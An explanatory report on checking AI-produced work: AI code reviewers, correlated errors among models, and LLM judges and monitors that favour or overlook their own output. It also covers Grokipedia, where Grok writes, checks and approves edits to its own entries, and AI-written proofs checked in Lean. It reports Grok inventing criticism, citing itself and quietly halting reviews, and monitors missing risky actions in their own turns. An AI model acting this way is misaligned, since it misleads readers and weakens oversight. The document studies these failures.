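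Both companies have mixed incentives. A runbook that causes an incident can no longer merge changes without review, so its maintainers have a reason to be careful. The Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test for its reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. This is a good defence against the reviewer gradually becoming more lenient. But both companies also want to spend less time on review, and Anthropic earns money if other companies trust Claude to review their changes.

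### The case for less human review

An AI reviewer only has to be better than the human review it replaces, which was often shallow. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people at the cloud company had approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes, and that many pull requests had no comments. The programmer Kent Beck argues in *Party of one for code review* that, across the profession, formal inspections were too tedious and the casual reviews that replaced them were too shallow. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced AI review, according to company figures in Redwerk's *Claude Code Review*.

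Vercel distinguishes agreeing on what to build from confirming that it works, and argues that most changes to mature code need only confirmation, which AI does well. The shipping example was harder to review because the code worked as the agent intended, and a reviewer could see the problem only by knowing what the company meant by $50.

Supporters can also point to results. Only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that reach production, so Meta may know more about its automatically approved changes than most companies know about the ones people approve. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the software company Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI approvals, while the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. That is encouraging, but 500 approvals are too few to rule out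 a low incident rate. If 0.6% of approvals caused an incident, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

The software company Intercom approves over 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer, according to its *AI is approving our pull requests*. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites Intercom's observation that all its past outages followed changes that a person had approved. This shows that human approval doesn't prevent every outage, but if people approved every change until recently, any outage before then would have followed a human-approved change. Rewind also cites a revert rate of 0.53% for Intercom's AI-written backend code and 5.39% for human-written code. These figures compare code by who wrote it rather than who approved it, and people may have been writing the harder changes.

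### What reverts and incidents miss

A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. If an engineer fixes the fault with a new change instead, the revert rate stays the same. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some reverts are only precautions and that it can be hard to tell which of several changes caused an incident.

Some serious faults can go unnoticed for a long time. If a change lets one customer read another's files, the program keeps working and nobody complains until someone discovers the gap. The same is true of a fee that is slightly wrong, or of code that becomes harder to maintain with each change. Human reviewers miss many of these faults too, but removing the reviewers removes one of the few chances to find such faults before they do harm.

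Nearly all of this evidence also comes from companies with a stake in the results. Meta's employees evaluated Meta's system, Anthropic sells the kind of reviewer it reports on, and a review vendor sponsored the LeadDev survey. Their figures may be accurate, but the companies chose what to measure and publish, and Meta has not released the underlying data.

Meta could get better evidence by having people review a random 1% of the changes RADAR approves, without telling them that RADAR had approved them. For the changes RADAR had merged by the time of the paper, that would have meant about 3,300 reviews. The results would show which serious faults Meta misses by leaving people out, including those that never led to a revert or an incident. Someone outside the RADAR team should choose the sample and judge the findings.

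## Experiments on who makes an independent reviewer

A company that wants a second opinion on an agent's code can ask another copy of the same model, a model from a different company, or a person. The best choice depends on how many faults each reviewer misses and how often the reviewers miss the same ones.

### The cost of shared misses

Suppose one reviewer misses a fault with probability p and another misses it with probability q. If their misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is

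P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are unrelated, and the second is what the overlap adds. For two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults, pq is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. Out of 1,000 faults, both reviewers miss 40 when r = 0 and 120 when r = 0.5. When r = 1, they miss 200, because the second reviewer catches nothing new.

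So a manager who multiplies the two miss rates could expect 40 missed faults and get 120. But a reviewer with correlated errors can still be useful. At r = 0.5, the second reviewer catches 80 of the 200 faults that the first one missed, half as many as a reviewer with uncorrelated errors would. These figures assume that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop a change.

### Separate authors, shared faults

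Some engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by running several separately written programs at once and using the majority's answer. This works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students used the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

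Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already helped to correct it. One explanation they suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong.

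Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary if the points form an obtuse triangle.

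Switching to a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different agents. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, but that may be because its models were better at geometry. Despite this overlap, taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Ron and colleagues used only one specification, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for other software.

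Both experiments compare authors with other authors. Reviewing is easier in some ways, because a reviewer may recognise a mistake in finished code that they would have made when writing it.

### A fresh context or another provider

Sion and April compared AI checkers directly on three small services. They specified one themselves, for documents and payments, while models from Mistral and Qwen specified the other two, for room booking and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote its own tests. A verifier in a fresh context then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. In the second phase, it also received up to six deliberately broken versions of the program that its tests had missed, so that it could improve the tests. One verifier was the same Claude model, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sion and April ran the experiment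 five times for each service.

The experiment used 46 planted faults to measure how good the tests were. Each fault was a small change that made a correct reference program fail a set of hidden tests while still passing the visible ones. The table gives the share of these faults that each set of tests detected, averaged over the five runs.

| Service | Planted faults | Builder's own tests | Same model, fresh context | GPT-5.5, fresh context |
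|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 14 | 77.1% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Room booking | 17 | 84.7% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Equipment loans | 15 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| All three | 46 | 85.1% | 95.4% | 85.1% |

Before the main runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses. The first was that the same model in a fresh context would detect more faults than the builder's own tests. The fresh-context model did better on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties (p = 0.006). The second was that the two verifiers, Claude and GPT-5.5, would differ, in either direction. Claude did better on 13 faults and GPT-5.5 on none, with 33 ties (p = 0.0005).

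The first result is good evidence that a fresh reviewer can improve on an author's tests, but the fresh context may not explain all of the improvement. The verifier also had more time to work and could practise on broken programs. Practice can't explain all of it either, because a verifier that saw only the specification still detected 90.6% of the faults. To separate the effect of a fresh context from that of extra work, Sion and April would have had to give the builder a similar budget for writing more tests in its original conversation.

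The second result is weak evidence about whether using a different provider helps in general. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they couldn't separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 may also have found fewer faults because it did less work. It used about 70,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per run, while the Claude verifier used 126,000.

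Starting from the specification also helped Claude verifiers notice gaps in it. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents specification, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The Claude verifiers that started without the code raised two of these points in most runs. A Claude verifier that saw the code from the beginning never raised them, perhaps because the program already seemed to settle them. GPT-5.5 never raised them either, although it also started without the code.

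### When the checker is wrong

The experiment also shows how a good reviewer can still work badly as a gate. A defect in the software that ran the verifiers' tests made certain tests crash on every program, including the correct reference. It caused 282 of the 323 test failures that Sion and April had attributed to invalid tests. They had excluded invalid tests from the detection rates, so the defect made the verifiers look slightly worse than they were. When they repaired the software and rescored the same tests, the Claude verifier detected 96% of the faults, GPT-5.5 87% and the builder 85%.

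A gate that required every test to pass would have done much worse. The builder's programs were all correct, but the Claude verifier's tests would have blocked them in 14 of 15 runs. With the defect repaired, they would still have blocked eight. Counting only valid tests reduced this to two, in which the tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters that computers can't encode, a case the specification didn't cover.

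The builder was right to dispute some of these failures. In one run, it pointed out that the tests were crashing because of how the software called them, and left its program unchanged. A project that lets an AI verifier block changes should therefore let the author of a change challenge a finding, and have someone else decide who is right. Since no faulty program reached the gate, Sion and April couldn't measure how many bad changes it would have stopped.

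### How much models' mistakes overlap

A verifier from another provider may still make many of the same mistakes as the model it checks, despite its different training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

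Models from the same company shared somewhat more mistakes than models from different companies. But accurate models also shared more mistakes, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models. A company that picks the best models from two providers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

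*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives more recent correlations that can be used in the formula above. Across 15 models and a mixed set of questions, errors had an average correlation of 0.528 between models from the same provider's family and 0.459 between models from different families. If two reviewers each missed 20% of faults, about 124 of 1,000 faults would get past both reviewers if they came from the same family, and about 113 if they came from different families. On a harder set of questions, the correlations were 0.402 and 0.380, which would make the difference even smaller. These models were answering questions rather than reviewing code, so the correlations between code reviewers could be higher or lower.

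Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges* is a good example: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges. If k judges all have the same correlation r with each other, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Here that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent judges would be expected to do this on less than one item in the whole set.

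Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 5.2% of the problems. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The 5.2% figure comes from just 17 problems, but no reviewer chosen from those 67 models would have answered any of them correctly.

How a project combines its reviewers' verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote a model that was right. Letting any reviewer block a change avoids this, but one mistaken reviewer can then hold up good work, as happened with Sion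 and April's gate.

### Why these findings are compatible

Research on correlated errors gives a reason to prefer a reviewer from another provider, but the reviewer from another provider in Sion and April's experiment found fewer faults. Both findings can be right, because how many faults a reviewer finds depends on its ability as well as on how much its errors overlap with the author's.

Suppose the same-family reviewer misses 20% of faults. With Chen's higher pair of correlations, a reviewer from another family loses its advantage if it misses about 24%. If it misses 30%, 144 of 1,000 faults get past both reviewers, compared with 124 for the same-family pair. In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 missed about 15% of the planted faults and the Claude verifier missed less than 5%. GPT-5.5 might have had more unusual blind spots and still been the worse choice. It also didn't do better than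 the Claude verifier on any single fault, so there is no sign that it compensated for a weakness in Claude.

The two kinds of research also measured different mistakes. Sion and April's builder understood the specification and wrote correct code, but it left some features untested. Another copy of Claude had the knowledge to test those features and only needed to look at the task afresh. The studies of correlated errors cover questions that models get wrong even when they start afresh. If Claude misreads the $50 threshold in the shipping example because of how it usually interprets such sentences, a fresh copy may well misread it too. A different model is a more promising check on such mistakes, but Sion and April couldn't test this because their builder never misread anything.

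A sensible order would be to give the reviewer a fresh context and the specification first, then consider another provider's model if it is about as capable. Another option is to raise the reviewer's effort setting. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review patches to Django, a widely used web framework. At a high effort setting, all three accepted fewer patches that looked plausible but were wrong, and identified the actual defect more often.

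### Do models favour their own work?

A reviewer can also be too lenient towards work that resembles its own, even without favoritism. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will give credit to every model that makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges still gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own (partial correlations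 of 0.35 to 0.65). Stopping a model from judging its own output therefore removes only part of this bias.

To test whether a judge favours itself, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring how often it prefers its own wrong answer, then subtracting how often it prefers an equally poor answer from a similar model. Only the difference counts as self-preference. Without this correction, a judge that errs because a question is hard can look biased.

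Two 2026 studies suggest that a judge's bias depends heavily on how the work is presented to it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style couldn't affect the results. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false.

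Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied models that monitor code and the use of software tools. The monitors missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared in their own previous turn than when a user presented the same actions in a new context. Unlike Chae and colleagues, they found that telling a model it was the author didn't cause this leniency by itself. Authorship labels may affect judgments of taste more than judgments of code, where a model has firmer grounds for its decision.

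Both results support giving the reviewer a new conversation and leaving out the author's name, which takes almost no effort. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test monitors on fixed examples from elsewhere. A monitor can do well on those and still be too lenient when it assesses what it has just done.

### What people miss in agents' code

People's mistakes may overlap less than models' do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Even so, human reviewers can miss faults in agents' code, which can be hard to check because it often looks finished.

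*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines duplicated code, a fault that reviewers may overlook. The study compared each new function in 617 pull requests from one project with the project's existing functions. The closest match in each pull request had an average similarity score of 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, which suggests that agents more often rewrote something that already existed. Across a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, on agents' work than on people's.

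GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* overstates this study by citing it as finding that reviewers "feel better about approving" agents' code. Huang and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in comments, and didn't ask reviewers how they felt or measure what they missed. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry with a bot.

Reviewers can also lack the information they need. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Respondents didn't reject changes just because AI had written them. But if a pull request doesn't explain why the change is needed, how it was tested or who is responsible for it, the reviewer has to work that out.

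*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly measured what people missed. Its 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automated checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, edit it and run their own examples.

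The reviewers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified the bad approvals.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks of the code, but in 23 of these they did something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

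In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread the evidence in five of those cases, and in four others they recognised the problem but failed to fix it. Participants who found defects took 10.8 minutes per task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed them. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak, but the possibility is worrying for reviewers who see long runs of good code from an agent.

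These rates aren't necessarily typical of professional code review. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects, and some were much harder than others, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The participants were also checking work they had requested themselves, like Ana when she gives Copilot a task. The study had no second group reviewing work that other people had requested, so it can't show whether somebody else would have done better.

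The results support some of GitHub's advice to reviewers. GitHub recommends following the most important part of a change from input to output, and asking for a new test that fails on the old code. Both are more likely to produce useful evidence than reading the whole change quickly or asking the agent whether the change is correct.

Even a reviewer who misses many faults can be useful. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults and a person misses 61%, as the participants did with silent defects. If their misses are unrelated, about 121 of 1,000 faults get past both, slightly fewer than the 124 that would get past two AI reviewers from the same family that each miss 20%. But none of these studies measured how much people's misses overlap with AI reviewers' misses. The overlap would probably grow if the person mainly checked what an agent had already found, as one of Bashi AI's engineers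 did.

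## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written and fact-checked by one AI system

Wikipedia forbids most AI-written article text and expects bot operators to get approval first. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched on 27 October 2025, leaves nearly all editorial work to the company's language model, Grok, which writes and fact-checks entries, chooses their sources and rules on corrections. This makes Grokipedia a nearly complete case of self-certification, and outside studies have shown some of the consequences.

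### How Grok produces an entry

A month before the launch, Musk said that Grok looks at a source such as a Wikipedia page, works out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrites the page to match, according to Fortune (2025). After the launch, he said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

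Grok made few changes to many of the Wikipedia pages it drew on. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared 883,858 of the 885,279 launch entries with Wikipedia and found that 56% carried a notice crediting it as the source of the text. They measured overlap with a model that turns short passages into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, entries with the notice averaged 0.90 and those without it averaged 0.77. One entry without the notice, about an Indian power station, reproduced Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996". Agreement between the two encyclopedias may therefore not be independent confirmation of a fact.

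Entries often carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". The label shows which system checked the entry, but not which claims it examined or what evidence it used. Where Grok also wrote the text, the label means that Grok checked its own work.

PolitiFact found a mistake in the entry on the Canadian singer Feist. Grok had copied Wikipedia's article and added that her father died in May 2021. It cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, published while he was still alive, so the dates alone show that the citation can't be right.

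### Who rules on corrections

Readers can't edit entries directly, but by November 2025 they could propose changes. According to The Verge's *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a reader highlights a passage, summarises the change in a form, and can add new wording and sources. Grok then decides whether to approve the change and, if it does, makes the edit itself.

| Duty | Who does it |
|---|---|
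| Writing entries and choosing sources | Grok, often starting from Wikipedia |
| Checking entries | Grok |
| Proposing corrections | Readers and Grok |
| Deciding on proposals and making the changes | Grok |
| Reconsidering a refusal | Grok, if someone submits a new proposal |
| Running Grok and the log of its decisions | xAI |

Readers can give feedback, but they can't approve or undo anything. People at xAI have plenty of control over the encyclopedia, but outsiders can't see how they use it.

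Grok soon became the main source of proposals too. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed the log, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's proposals rose sharply in December and grew to more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own proposals and 70% of people's, so it was not approving its own automatically. For example, it rejected its own suggestion to mention in Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, on the grounds that the episode was a minor personal conflict.

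Acceptance rates don't show whether the decisions were right, though, and they can't rule out favouritism, because Grok's proposals may have differed in quality from people's. At least one of Grok's proposals was plainly wrong. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, one day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't say whether Grok accepted the proposal.

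### Proving that something never happened

In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, New York Times reporter Savage (2026) describes trying to get false claims removed from an entry about himself. Grok had invented criticism of his work and the articles in which it supposedly appeared.

A volunteer who had already submitted more than 100 edits asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors and correct the entry. Grok refused on the grounds that the request was too vague and that the post was self-published by someone with a motive, without independent confirmation. Savage concedes that this is a reasonable general policy, but he had no independent source to offer because newspapers don't report that an article was never written.

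According to the entry, a National Review writer had accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement. Savage then suggested that the volunteer add a Justice Department press release showing that the agreement didn't exist until 19 August. This time, Grok deleted the passage. It also accepted the same blog post as reliable because the post came from the subject of the entry. Savage later persuaded Grok to fix or delete most of the other false claims.

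Grok applied a stricter standard of evidence to removing the story than to publishing it. Wikipedia's policy puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a disputed statement, so an editor there could have deleted the passage because nobody could find the cited articles. Savage had an obvious interest in the outcome, but he quotes both of Grok's rulings at length, and they are hard to reconcile.

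### The log and the four-month freeze

Much of what outsiders know about Grok's decisions comes from the site's own log. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, compared the log with a copy the Tow Center had made earlier and found that many proposals Grok had accepted now appeared as rejected. The probable cause was a mass rewrite of the site on 14 March 2026, after which the software could no longer find the passages readers had highlighted. In the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits had changed to "rejected", though the text still seemed to include them.

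This looks like a software fault rather than an attempt to hide anything. But the live log didn't show it, and DiResta and Robertson could detect it only because someone outside the company had kept a copy.

Researchers also collected 225,496 proposed edits to 34,519 pages. Grok approved 76.5% of the proposed factual updates before late April, when it stopped making decisions. Readers kept submitting about 216 proposals a week, and by August 13,002 were awaiting a decision. About 480 pages had archived copies from before and after 24 April, and none of those pages had changed.

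CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that the checks resumed in September. Version 0.3 of the site followed, with a redesigned page of live edits, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

Besides guarding against fraud and error, separating duties among several parties lets work continue when one of them stops. If one Wikipedia volunteer stops working, the others can still correct the article. At Grokipedia, the writing, the checking and the only known route for corrections all stopped at the same time.

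### How good the entries are

Triedman and Mantzarlis sorted citations by Wikipedia editors' ratings of the sources. Sources that the editors consider generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Blacklisted sources were rare on both sites, but 5.5% of Grokipedia's entries cited at least one, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles. Among Grokipedia's entries on controversial topics, 21.7% did.

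Wikipedia naturally does well by its own editors' standards. Grokipedia also cites almost twice as many sources in total, which gives each entry more chances to include a bad one. But ratings from outside Wikipedia pointed the same way, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to the better-rated sites. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations. (Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the Wikipedia world, but did this work independently of it.)

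The evidence seems to conflict on whether Grokipedia cites academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in matching articles. Grokipedia had a smaller share of academic citations in 69% of 1,000 heavily revised pairs, and in 88% of 200 pairs on core topics collected in September 2026. Classifying citations is probably the better method, because a list of top sites leaves out the many journals and publishers that each receive only a few citations.

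*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of Grokipedia's accuracy. It uses a sample of 1,000 Grokipedia entries that have counterparts among Wikipedia's most-edited articles. An AI model extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia entry and compared them with the Wikipedia article. It classified 79.1% of the claims as true, 1.8% as false and 19.1% as impossible to verify from that article.

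With 1.8% of claims false, about one entry in six would have at least one false claim among the ten tested if mistakes were spread at random (1 − 0.982¹⁰ ≈ 0.17). The model may have marked too many claims false, since a person who reviewed 99 of its verdicts counted 24 false claims, compared with the model's 33. The choice of Wikipedia as the standard matters more, because the test counted any mistake Grok copied from Wikipedia as true and could count Grok's corrections as false.

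Grok's rewriting changed the tone of entries more than the basic story. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that the actors and their relations stayed largely the same. On some topics, the openings of Grokipedia's entries used more language of conflict or praise than Wikipedia's. They also found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages that already had many references. This is an odd choice if the aim is to fix poorly supported articles, though these pages were often disputed as well.

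### The case for automated checking

Musk argues that Grok can search whatever is publicly available, fix Wikipedia's mistakes and add context. In the first months, a typical proposal got a decision in about three minutes, and by August 2026 the site had more than six million entries. DiResta and Robertson are critical of how xAI runs the site, and DiResta has had to correct an entry about herself, but they say that many entries are thorough and well structured.

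Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits Grok with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's entry on the actress Ellen David, which organised her roles in a table, while Wikipedia's had one long sentence. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* accepts that Grok can find text on the web faster than volunteers, but questions whether it has access to books and articles that aren't online.

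A single checker could also apply the same standard everywhere, whereas a Wikipedia article depends partly on who happens to be watching it. Grok hasn't done this so far; The Verge found that it made opposite decisions on similar requests, much as it did with Savage's blog post.

Wikipedia doesn't require a second person's approval for most human edits either, and false statements there can survive for years. But a reader who notices one can remove it without first convincing its author. Grokipedia could similarly let Grok keep writing entries and making undisputed corrections in minutes, while someone else ruled on objections.

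### Circular sourcing

A separate checker can still fail if the evidence comes indirectly from the author, a problem called circular sourcing. Someone publishes an unsupported statement, and another site or AI system repeats it without giving its origin. Later, someone cites the repetition as support for the original statement. A checker who follows the reference then finds a real page that makes the claim.

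Wikipedia had this problem long before language models. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Newspapers and websites repeated it, and when The New Yorker told the story in 2014, Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 piece in The Telegraph as evidence. By then the claim had become partly true, because the repetition had led some people to use the name.

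With Grok, the loop can be much shorter. A user of Musk's social network X asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok gave an answer that it described at the end as "some solid, some speculative", and the conversation became a public web page. Grokipedia's entry on Verhofstadt then cited that page for a sentence about how a food contamination scandal had affected public trust. The sentence may well be true, but the citation adds no evidence because it leads back to Grok.

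Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to shared Grok conversations, about one in 40,000 of Grokipedia's citations. This count is a minimum for circular sourcing because it covers only links that are easy to recognise. A news article based on a chatbot's answer, for example, would look like an independent source.

Other AI systems create more opportunities for a Grokipedia claim to return as apparent support for itself. This can happen if one of them cites Grokipedia in an answer, someone publishes that answer, and Grok later finds it. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis by Ahrefs, a company that studies web searches, which found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million.

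A false claim can also appear in an official record. Grokipedia's original entry on DiResta stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. DiResta calls this a fabrication in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Someone had already repeated the claim in testimony to Congress, so a checker could have found it in an official record, though the record proves only that someone said it. Grokipedia corrected the entry about two weeks after DiResta reported the error.

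Counting sources is therefore a poor test, because a hundred pages that copied one statement provide no more evidence than the page they copied. The checker has to look for the statement's earliest appearance and ask what it was based on. The claim about the coati traced back only to Breves's edit.

### Why claims are harder to check than code

Anyone can test the shipping function from the earlier example by running it on a $60 basket with a $20 discount, but most statements in an encyclopedia can't be tested this way. A checker can't run a test to find out how a scandal in 1999 affected Belgians' trust in their institutions, for example. The checker usually has to rely on what other people wrote, and some of them may have copied the statement in question.

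Software can still check parts of a claim's support, such as whether the cited page exists, is recent enough to report the event, and mentions the person concerned. These checks would have caught the Feist citation and some of the articles that Grok invented about Savage. But they would have accepted the reference for the Brazilian aardvark, because The Telegraph had used the name.

A claim can also become false without anyone editing it. A sentence calling SpaceX a privately held company was true until its shares began public trading in June 2026. When DiResta and Robertson published their findings in August, Grokipedia still hadn't added the public offering to its SpaceX entry, although several readers had proposed it. A gate that works like a required check on code would never have re-examined the old sentence, because nobody had changed it.

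Code can also break without an edit, for instance when an outside service changes, but users often notice because something stops working. An outdated sentence reads as well as it did when someone approved it. Approval of a claim therefore needs a date, and people other than the author need a way to have the claim reviewed again when circumstances change.

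## Computer-checked proofs: the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem

Mathematics is easier to check than an encyclopedia. A proved theorem doesn't become outdated, and if the author writes the proof in a suitable language, a computer can check every step. In November 2026, mathematicians used such a check to confirm within a day that an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, although the proof was far too long for anyone to read.

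### How a proof checker works

Suppose you want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, you might write that if the numbers are 2a and 2b, their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, you write both the statement and the proof as code. Lean expands the proof into a longer version that includes every detail, such as the rule of arithmetic that turns 2a + 2b into 2(a + b). A small program called the kernel then accepts the theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

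The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a false step should fail even if the author was careless, dishonest or a language model that was guessing. The part of Lean that expands the proof needn't be reliable either, because the kernel checks what it produces. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls that part "untrusted by design". A proof also covers every case in the statement, whereas the tests in the shipping example covered only four baskets.

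The programmer Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, in theory it matters only that a proof exists, even if it is ugly or absurdly long. The obstacle used to be the labour of writing the proof. Langley cites the team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, who spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. Language models can now do much of this work, and nobody has to trust them for the result to count.

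But the kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, got past both the official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker. Lawrence Paulson, who created another proof assistant, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had found more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is some reason to use a second checker, although these bugs were found by a deliberate search.

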